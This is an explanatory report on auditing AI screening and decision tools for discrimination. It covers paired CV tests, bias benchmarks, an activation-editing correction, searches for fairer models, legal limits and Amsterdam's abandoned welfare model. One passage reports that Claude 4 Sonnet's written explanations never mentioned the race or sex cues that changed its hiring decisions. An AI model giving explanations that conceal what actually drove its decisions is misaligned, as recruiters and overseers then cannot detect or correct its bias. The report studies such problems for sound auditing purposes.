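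The researchers therefore varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 CVs. With the wording held fixed, a man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised the salary in four of eight comparisons. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Real CVs and references may well describe men and women differently, so the wording effect could still harm women. Hiding names wouldn't remove this effect, so it calls for a different remedy.

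The result also depended on which output the researchers examined. The salaries favoured men, but the models suggested management jobs only slightly more often for men than for women. The recommendations described women as warmer, largely because the models repeated adjectives from the CVs. A tester should measure the output that the tool uses to make its decision.

A test that finds no gap means little if the model didn't detect the signal of ethnic group, so that is also worth checking. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group, the models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They did so only 48% of the time for Native American versions and 8% for white ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell.

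A disability or a career break is harder to vary on its own, because adding a disability award to a CV also adds an achievement, and removing a year of work also removes experience. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it listed disability-related awards, although extra awards ought to help. It would be fairer to compare that CV with one that lists an equivalent award from an organisation unrelated to disability.

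To test for bias about career breaks, a tester can keep the gap and change only the reason, for example from parental leave to travel. This measures the effect of the reason but not of the gap itself. Leaving out such tests would be a serious flaw. According to a review cited by Keita and colleagues, experiments found that human employers discriminated against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

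### How the setting changes the result

StereoSet is an older benchmark in which a model chooses among a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated answer. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the same answers but adds a short introduction that varies the place, year, style and observer. The style can be gossip, conversation or a direct statement, and the observer can be similar to or different from the person addressed.

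The most detailed run tested each of 50 questions in 360 settings, covering every combination of 12 places, 5 years, 3 styles and 2 observers. The table shows how often each change significantly raised the share of stereotyped answers.

| Change in the introduction | Models with a significant increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gossip instead of a direct statement | 5 of 6 | 7.0 points |
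| An unlike observer instead of a similar one | 3 of 6 | 13.3 points |
| The year 1990 instead of 2030 | 4 of 6 | 9.1 points |

A larger run tested eight models on 4,229 questions in 72 settings. The year had a significant effect of 1.5 to 8.0 points on all eight. Gossip reduced stereotyped answers in some Llama and Mistral models, the opposite of its effect in the smaller run. The paper counts 13 models but names only 12 in its two main runs.

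The study is good evidence that a score from one setting may not hold in another. It is weaker evidence of discrimination, because the prompt asked which answer "most people would consider typical". A model could give a more stereotyped answer for 1990 only because it has learned that attitudes have changed.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried decisions about jobs, loans and calling the police. In the hiring example, GPT-3.5 chose a candidate with a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, 20% of the time when the scenario was set in 2024 and 2% when it was set in 1985. Basu and Chakraborty describe these examples as exploratory, not as audits. The shift could also reflect knowledge of history, because the three candidates had different degrees and experience and the prompt asked whom most hiring managers would choose.

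Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to decide whether to interview job candidates. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four models whose internals can be inspected: Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt was simple and the CVs differed only in signs of race or sex, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

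The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its careers page. Some prompts also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. With Mistral, the racial gap grew from 2 to 11 points. These gaps could also be direct discrimination, since the law protects white people and men too.

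The effect was hard to predict. With details about Meta added, the three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also included a requirement to select only the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that requirement, so the researchers replaced it with an older version for that test. Removing the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference.

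The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. A recruiter who checked those explanations would therefore have seen no sign of this bias.

What did reduce the gaps was a change inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers calculated the average activations for texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and used the difference to find a direction u that carries information about race. While the model read a CV, they adjusted each activation v:

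new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u measures how far the activation points in the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every CV to the midpoint, so the model has less information about race to act on. Gaps fell to under 2.5 points in every case and usually to under 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The researchers made this change only in the four open models. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't alter its activations and would have to ask the vendor to do it. The study also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only Black and white candidates and two sexes, so an employer can't tell from the reported gaps what to expect from its own tool.

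### Can a general benchmark stand in for the actual task?

The best-known bias benchmark for language models is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). It contains over 58,000 examples in nine categories, including age, disability and ethnicity, according to *Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025). Some questions give enough information for an answer, and others leave it out by design. For example, if a question says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered.

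*MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on compliance risks in model training, gives the bias score for questions without enough information:

bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Here r is the share of stereotyped answers among those that pick a person. Suppose a model correctly declines to answer 900 of 1,000 such questions, and 70 of its other 100 answers follow the stereotype. Then r is 0.7, and the model's score is 100 × 0.1 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 4. A model that always declines scores 0, the ideal result. But a tool that ranks CVs has to put somebody first and can't decline, so a perfect BBQ score is weak evidence of whom it would choose.

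In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. The models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. One likely reason is that either sexism or bad reasoning could lead a model to say that John is strong. The finding concerns BBQ's accuracy, which developers report more often than its bias score. The weak agreement between bias tests may also mean that they measure different kinds of bias, not that any of them is badly made.

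*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared abstract tests with realistic tasks. In one abstract test, models had to work out whether "he" or "she" in a sentence meant the physician or the secretary. In the realistic tasks, they wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English. Both kinds of test measured how the models linked occupations with men or women.

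Among three sizes of the Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three abstract tests. On realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on another well either. These models are old, and a ranking of three sizes is crude, but Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem in newer models, where results on even a simple hiring test didn't predict results on a more realistic one. An employer should not choose a model for hiring based on its BBQ score.

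### What developers publish

Desai and colleagues list eleven commercial models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Developers reported BBQ accuracy for three of them. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

Later system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, are not much more helpful to an employer. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 list the same three bias and integrity tests: political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the political test checks whether Claude treats opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. This has little to do with discrimination between applicants.

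OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias evaluation, of "first-person fairness", meaning whether the model treats users differently depending on who they are. In 2024 the company studied how a user's name changed ChatGPT's answers in 66 kinds of task, for two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI acknowledges in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* that the study focused mainly on English and common American names. In a hiring tool, the user is the recruiter, so a test based on the user's name doesn't measure how the model treats applicants.

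In 2023, Anthropic published a test of decisions about other people, using invented scenarios such as hiring and lending. Simple instructions not to discriminate greatly reduced the gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks took scenarios and one of their instructions from that study, and their results are a good reason not to rely on such instructions today.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that systems built on a model need tests specific to their context, which a developer can't run for every customer. But if a developer knows that many customers use its model to screen job applicants, it could publish at least one realistic hiring test.

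### A test of a CV-ranking assistant

An employer might use an AI assistant to rank job applications 30 at a time, after which a recruiter reads the top ten. To find out whether a woman's name changes an applicant's chance of reaching the top ten, the employer could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the configuration. The test should use the full prompt as deployed, including the company description and any instruction to be selective, with the same model version, settings and file format.
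2. Choose 40 real job adverts from the past year that cover the main types of job.
3. Write ten test CVs for each advert. Most should be close to the cut-off, because a name is unlikely to change the result for an outstanding or hopeless candidate.
4. Make two copies of each CV, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, drawn from long lists. Everything else stays the same.
5. Put one copy among 29 other CVs, shuffle them and run the assistant. Then replace it with the other copy and run the assistant again with the same 29 CVs in the same order. Repeat both runs five times, with a new order each time.
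6. Record whether each copy reached the top ten, and count every refusal or unusable answer.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, describe a way to write the CVs. They listed the required and preferred qualifications in each of 186 live job adverts and had two language models write a CV with exactly the required qualifications. They then made better versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and worse versions by removing one to three required ones. A person should check the CVs, since the researchers found minor errors in four of the 80 pairs they reviewed.

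The better and worse versions test whether the assistant can do its basic job of picking the more qualified candidate. When candidates differed by one qualification, the nine models in the study picked the better one between 44% and 93% of the time. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Most models' errors came from declining to choose, which isn't an option for a tool that has to rank candidates.

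Castleman and colleagues also made models choose between equally qualified candidates. The models generally picked white men least often, but the pattern varied by job and shrank or reversed for a sales role that required German. GPT-5 showed almost no difference. An employer that tests a model only on its software engineering adverts could therefore miss a gap in other jobs.

For the imagined employer, the first run of all 400 pairs might give these counts.

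| | Woman's copy in the top ten | Woman's copy not in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Man's copy in the top ten | 150 | 34 |
| Man's copy not in the top ten | 16 | 200 |

The men's copies reached the top ten 184 times (46.0%) and the women's 166 times (41.5%), a ratio of 0.90. The usual significance test for paired results, McNemar's test, uses only the 50 pairs in which the results differed:

(|34 − 16| − 1)² / (34 + 16) = 5.8

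A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The ordinary z-test, which treats the copies as 800 unrelated people, would give z = 1.3, which is not significant. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because the two copies in each pair have identical qualifications.

Some of the 50 changes are random, since language models can give different answers to the same request. The employer can find out how many by running the men's copies twice with nothing changed. If the result changes in 30 of 400 cases, 15 in each direction, many of the 50 changes are random. But random changes roughly cancel out, while the changes between the men's and women's copies favour men by 18.

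The calculation still overstates the evidence, because results for ten CVs written for the same advert tend to be similar. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by also treating each advert as one observation. The employer can calculate how often each copy reached the top ten over the five runs, subtract the woman's share from the man's, and average the differences for each advert. Suppose the 40 averages have a mean of 4.5 points and a standard deviation of 15:

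t = 4.5 / (15 / √40) = 1.9

That is just below the 2.02 needed for significance with 40 adverts. The employer should add more adverts, because extra runs of the same CVs reduce only the random variation in the model's answers.

A rough formula gives the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap d, where q is the share of pairs whose results differ:

n = (1.96 × √q + 0.84 × √(q − d²))² / d²

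When q is 12.5%, as it is here, detecting a gap of 4.5 points takes about 480 pairs, and detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 2,450. Both numbers rise when results from the same advert tend to be similar.

The employer should publish or keep the four counts, the prompts, the model version, the variation between runs and the number of refusals. *Position* (2026) proposes a standard "fairness card" containing much of this information, so others can compare results between versions.

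### What matched CVs miss about real applicants

The figures of 46.0% and 41.5% are not estimates of real selection rates, because the employer chose CVs close to the cut-off. Artificial CVs may also be easier to judge than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised CVs posted on Reddit, the models picked the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average.

A more important limitation is that swapping names tests only for direct discrimination. An assistant that marks down every career break would treat both copies of an application identically and still reject mothers at a higher rate. The employer therefore also needs the selection rates of its real applicants, by sex and job.

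The two results can disagree. If the paired test finds no gap but the assistant selects a much smaller share of women than men among real applicants, the employer should look at what else differs between the men's and women's applications. If the paired test finds a gap but the real selection rates are equal, the women who applied may be better qualified on average, and the assistant may be cancelling out their advantage.

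## Acting on the result and testing again

After finding a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, an organisation should find its source, ask whether it can justify the practice, look for an alternative, decide what to do and record why.

The hiring tool in the worked example recommends 50% of group A and 38% of group B. People from group B may have applied for jobs that are harder to get, which can be tested by comparing applicants for the same job. Managers may also have underrated them in the reviews that define "qualified", which can be tested by having independent assessors score work samples. Or the tool may give lower scores for something more common in group B, such as a foreign diploma. To test this, the developer can retrain the tool without the diploma variable and see whether the gap narrows.

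Repeating that last check for every variable is called drop-one analysis. It works best when a model has few variables. In a model with hundreds, other variables, such as the language of the CV or the name of the first employer, may carry the same information as the diploma. Removing the diploma then barely changes the gap, even if foreign diplomas are the cause.

### Justifying the gap

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders handle this work. US law has forbidden discrimination in lending for about fifty years, and regulators send examiners to check that lenders comply. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it "meets a legitimate business need".

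One lender in the study compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the groups' past default rates. If the model does not widen the past difference between groups, the lender considers the legal risk low. But a match with past rates does not show that the lender needs this model rather than another. The past rates may also reflect past treatment, since a borrower who pays a higher interest rate is more likely to default.

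Under EU law, the means must be "necessary", which is hard to argue if another model would perform as well with a smaller gap between groups. In both the EU and the US, the justification therefore depends partly on what else the organisation could have used.

### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but misjudge different people. The hiring tool and the hypothetical second tool in this table each get 240 of 1,200 applicants wrong.

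| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, qualified but missed | 100 | 110 |
| Group A, unqualified but recommended | 100 | 90 |
| Group B, qualified but missed | 12 | 6 |
| Group B, unqualified but recommended | 28 | 34 |
| All mistakes | 240 | 240 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 50% and 38% | 48% and 44% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Differences like this can arise by chance. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to use, so a developer who runs the same program twice gets two slightly different models. The two models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about borderline applicants. If the second model happens to favour more borderline applicants from group B, the gap narrows.

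Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) show in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that a developer who deliberately searches among nearly equally accurate models can find a much fairer one than a random choice typically would.

The second tool is less discriminatory by selection rate, the usual American measure. But it selects 78% of the qualified people in group A and 90% of those in group B, while the first tool selected 80% in each group. An organisation should decide which measure it wants to improve before it starts searching for an alternative tool.

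A firm might object that it can't close the gap without losing accuracy, because the groups' base rates differ. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show when that is true. In the worked example, a perfect tool would recommend 500 people from group A and 60 from group B. If it also recommended 40 unqualified people from group B, the selection rates would be equal, and its true positive rate minus its false positive rate would be 0.94, compared with 0.60 for the employer's tool. Requiring equal selection rates would therefore limit the performance only of tools far better than this one. However, the calculation assumes that the developer knows who is qualified, so it doesn't prove that anyone could build the better tool.

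### How the search works

A basic search for a less discriminatory alternative has five steps.

1. Choose the measure of the gap and the tolerance, meaning how much performance the organisation will give up. A tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy allows the hiring tool 12 more mistakes per 1,200 applicants.
2. Train many candidate models, varying the random choices, the variables, the settings and perhaps the type of model.
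3. Test the candidates on data kept out of training, and discard any outside the tolerance.
4. Pick the remaining candidate with the smallest gap.
5. Compare that candidate with the original model on fresh data.

Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend comparing different types of model first, which takes fewer resources than adjusting the settings of one type many times.

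Dai and colleagues advise using the widest tolerance for lost accuracy that the business can accept, because the number of candidates grows quickly as the tolerance widens. But they also find that, with enough data, the average candidate loses as much accuracy as the tolerance allows, so a firm that sets it at two points should be prepared for a loss of that size.

In the interview study of lenders, a few participants described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the original's. Most relied mainly on drop-one analysis, which one engineer called "an old school method" that no longer works. One bank often skipped statistical tests of ordinary credit models, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change.

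How much performance a model could lose was often disputed. Some firms accepted no loss. One participant complained that some modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in a performance score as meaningful. Another pointed out that a firm might let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse the same loss to reduce a gap between groups. That criticism is fair, because avoiding a loss too small to justify retraining is unlikely to be a business necessity.

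At these lenders, the fair lending team could recommend an alternative, but business executives could reject it and accept the legal risk. The study did not cover small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have made their firms look better than they are, so its findings do not show how common each practice is.

### Gains that vanish on new data

A candidate may have the smallest measured gap only by chance. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true gap of 12 percentage points, and the developer tests each on a different random sample of 1,000 people from group A and 200 from group B. The smallest measured gap would typically be only 2 or 3 points, but testing the same candidate on fresh data would give a gap of about 12.

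Laufer and colleagues tested whether the gains from choosing among many models persist on data not used to make the choice. They repeatedly drew up to 100 models from a pool of 10,000, chose the one with the smallest gap on one part of the data, and measured its gap on another part. In a large data set on income, the chosen models' gaps were 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average model's. Some of the chosen models also performed better than average, and others performed worse.

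In a smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already small, the search produced no significant improvement. The chosen candidate had the smallest gap on new data only about 1% of the time, roughly as often as a random pick from 100 would. Searching therefore works only with enough data, and a firm should report the gap on fresh data rather than the gap it used to choose the model.

The same problem can arise in court. A claimant who has the firm's records could write a program that selects exactly the people who turned out to be qualified, but the program would be useless for anyone new. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably expect it to be as accurate on new people and to have a significantly smaller gap.

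They also warn against punishing a firm because a model it rejected later proves fairer. In their experiments, even a careful search often failed to select the model that did best on new data. It would be fairer to judge the firm on what it could have known when it chose.

### When the search may stop

Critics in the financial industry object that the search for a less discriminatory model has no natural end, because the next model might always be fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. A firm decides how large an improvement would justify the cost of training one more model, and stops training new ones when the expected improvement falls below that level.

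The firm can't know the expected improvement exactly, but it can calculate an upper limit:

limit = smallest gap so far × highest plausible chance that the next model beats it

After t models, with 95% confidence, that chance is at most:

1 − (20 × (t − 1) + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))

Suppose the employer trains 100 models and the best has a gap of 8 points. The chance that the next model beats it is at most 7.4%, so that model should narrow the gap by no more than 0.59 points on average. If the employer continues to 1,000 models and the best gap is 7 points, the limit on the average improvement is 0.07 points. The employer can check this limit after every model without weakening the guarantee, and can show the calculation to a court.

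On three public data sets, the average improvement from training one more model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, sooner than this cautious limit implies. The gap often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 points. Training cost about $0.00004 per model.

Hays and colleagues used samples of only 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, which makes training more expensive and the models more alike, so they would probably gain less from repeated runs. The rule also covers only repeated runs of one fixed training procedure, so a firm can't use it to conclude that a new variable or a different target would not help. In the healthcare case described earlier, the improvement came from predicting illness instead of cost, and retraining the cost model would probably not have produced it.

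### Other remedies

| Remedy | When it helps most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Better labels or new variables | The tool misjudges people from one group | Time and money |
| Reweighting the training data | Past decisions were biased | Misleads the model if the recorded difference is real |
| Penalising gaps during training | The developer controls the training | Uses group membership to build the model |
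| A different cut-off for everyone | Many people from one group score just below the cut-off | Changes how many people the tool selects |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | The developer can't retrain the model | Often unlawful |
| Dropping the tool | No version is acceptable | The old procedure may be worse |

Reweighting makes some training records count for more than others. A common formula is:

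weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) / share of records with both

In the worked example, each qualified person from group B would count as 1.56 people and each unqualified person as 0.76. For group A, the weights would be 0.93 and 1.07. After weighting, 47% of each group would count as qualified. This could make the data more accurate if managers had underrated group B, but if the difference in qualifications is real, the model would learn from data that misrepresent the applicants.

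### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is better off. The employer could equalise its selection rates in at least three ways.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 500 (50%) | 76 (38%) |
| Recommend fewer people from group A | 380 (38%) | 76 (38%) |
| Recommend more people from group B | 500 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
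| Keep the total at 576 | 480 (48%) | 96 (48%) |

All three raise the impact ratio to 1, but the first takes 120 interviews from group A without giving any to group B. When the number of interviews is fixed, some people must lose if others gain. That limit doesn't apply to a medical tool that detects an illness better in one group, and making it miss more patients in that group would harm them without helping anyone. An organisation should therefore report each group's rates before and after a correction, not just the gap between them.

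### When the correction may be unlawful

A correction that treats individuals differently because of their group can itself be direct discrimination. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer that lowered the hiring tool's cut-off for one ethnic group to reduce the gap would therefore risk violating Title VII, the same law under which the gap itself might be unlawful.

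Discarding a test after seeing the results can also be risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An employer takes less legal risk if it tests and corrects a tool before its results affect any real applicant.

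EU law allows some positive action, but the Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995). Article 4a of the AI Act permits organisations to process data on ethnic origin to correct bias, but it does not settle whether discrimination law allows a separate cut-off for each ethnic group.

Using group data only to compare finished models carries less legal risk, because the chosen model applies the same rule to everyone. Lawyers at some of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied approved this. Many other lenders avoid using group data anywhere in development. Black and colleagues disagree with the reading of the law behind that avoidance but do not argue the point in the study.

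Caution about group data can make corrections slow and clumsy. At many lenders, only a separate compliance team is allowed to see group data. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without seeing the analysis that found the problem. Another lender gives modellers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, because it fears that repeated runs would indirectly reveal applicants' race.

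### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice and still abandoned "Smart Check", a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. An investigation could involve bank statements and home visits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 variables, such as assets and previous benefits, but not nationality or sex.

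Amsterdam's main measure was the share of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this with other measures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
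| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The size and direction of the bias depended on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who needed none, but the difference was only 29% by the city's measure. The city's figure was lower because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in these data did need investigation. By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

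For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data by nationality, the gap nearly disappeared. A live pilot with nearly 1,600 applications followed in 2023.

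| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model | About equal | The city made no correction |
| Live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The applicants may have changed since 2021, investigators may have judged cases differently once their decisions had consequences, or the reversal may be due to chance. If half the pilot's applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would not be statistically significant (z of about 1.4). It would be significant if the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men (z of about 2.1).

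Among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged. As a side effect, reweighting widened that gap. The city had not tested for bias against parents. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing trade-offs between fairness measures as mathematically guaranteed.

Accounts of the pilot's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model led to more investigations and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not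 directly compare the two methods over the same months.

In November 2023 the alderman responsible stopped the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Stopping was reasonable, since the city could not rule out discrimination and had little evidence of a benefit. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased, and those decisions need testing too.

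### Monitoring and triggers for a new test

A test result applies to one version of a system, used in one way on one population. Applicants, cut-offs, forms and recruiters' habits all change over time, so an organisation should keep monitoring each group's selection and error rates, how often staff override the system, and how many people have no recorded group.

Monthly figures can be too noisy for small groups. With 200 applicants a year from group B, the hiring tool handles about 17 a month. If the true selection rate is 38%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 12 percentage points in a single month by chance, compared with about 5 points over six months. Measuring over longer periods reduces false alarms but takes longer to reveal a real problem.

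Some events should trigger a new test at once:

- a new version of the model, or of a language model underneath it;
- a change to the prompt, the variables, the cut-off or the application form;
- use for a new job, in a new place or on a new population;
- a change in how staff use the output, such as no longer reading rejected applications;
- a gap that exceeds a limit set in advance, or a pattern of complaints.

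Even without such an event, a fixed expiry date is useful because slow changes may not trigger an alarm. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require providers to monitor performance after sale and to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but it doesn't set a general interval for repeating a bias test.

### What a test report must contain

*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, is an example of a report that outsiders can't judge. It states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing procedure does on "almost all sensitive characteristics", but gives no rates, counts or measure. The entry marks the model as out of use, yet still lists its advantages and does not mention the bias in the pilot.

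American lenders often write a detailed memo for examiners when they want to use a model with a disparate impact. The memo describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results. It also states whether the lender found any viable alternatives and, if so, why it did or didn't adopt them. An outsider needs somewhat more information than the memo contains.

| The report should give | So that a reader can check |
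|---|---|
| The version, decision, place, dates and people's role | Whether the result applies to the present use |
| The source of the data, and everyone excluded or of unknown group | Whether the test covered the people affected |
| The definition of the right answer | Whether biased labels could hide a gap |
| The measures and limits, with the date of choosing them | Whether the tester picked a flattering measure afterwards |
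| Counts of correct and wrong decisions for each group | Other measures, and the role of chance |
| The same figures for the procedure that the system replaces | Whether dropping the system would help |
| The number of candidates, the tolerance and the results on fresh data | Whether the search was serious |
| The decision, the reasons, the person responsible and the expiry date | Who must act, and when |

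The organisation should also keep the code and a record of which data it used for training and testing. Amsterdam was unusually open, and ran the journalists' tests on its own data so that they never saw personal records. But it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report.

### Why an organisation may prefer not to test

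A test can create evidence against the organisation that runs it. An employer that measures an impact ratio of 0.6 may have to give that figure to a rejected applicant's lawyer, a risk it would avoid by not testing. A lawyer in the lending study said that testing without a legal mandate could add to a firm's legal risk. Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which is consistent with this concern.

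One answer is to make failing to test risky too. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should make reasonable efforts to search for such algorithms, because claimants are poorly placed to find alternatives and defendants have had little incentive to look. It also suggests that less discriminatory models exist in nearly all cases of disparate impact. That may be too optimistic for small data sets, as the German credit results suggest, but a duty to search doesn't depend on always finding one.

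Regular inspection is another answer, and the lending study offers good evidence for it. Participants said examinations by regulators influenced their work more than the threat of private lawsuits did. One lawyer said without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". But some firms mainly tried to produce documents that would satisfy the examiner, and one engineer said lenders tested credit models mostly for race and sex because regulators accepted that. Inspection also depends on the government of the day. For example, the US consumer finance regulator recently removed disparate-impact liability from its lending rules.

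Lawmakers can also protect those who test. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already lets a lender keep the results of some self-tests confidential if it takes appropriate corrective action. But this covers only tests that create new information, such as sending trained testers to pose as borrowers, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files. Extending the protection to such analysis would remove one reason not to test a scoring model. The corrective action requirement should stay, because without it a lender could find a serious disparity, leave it in place and keep the evidence from the people it turned down.
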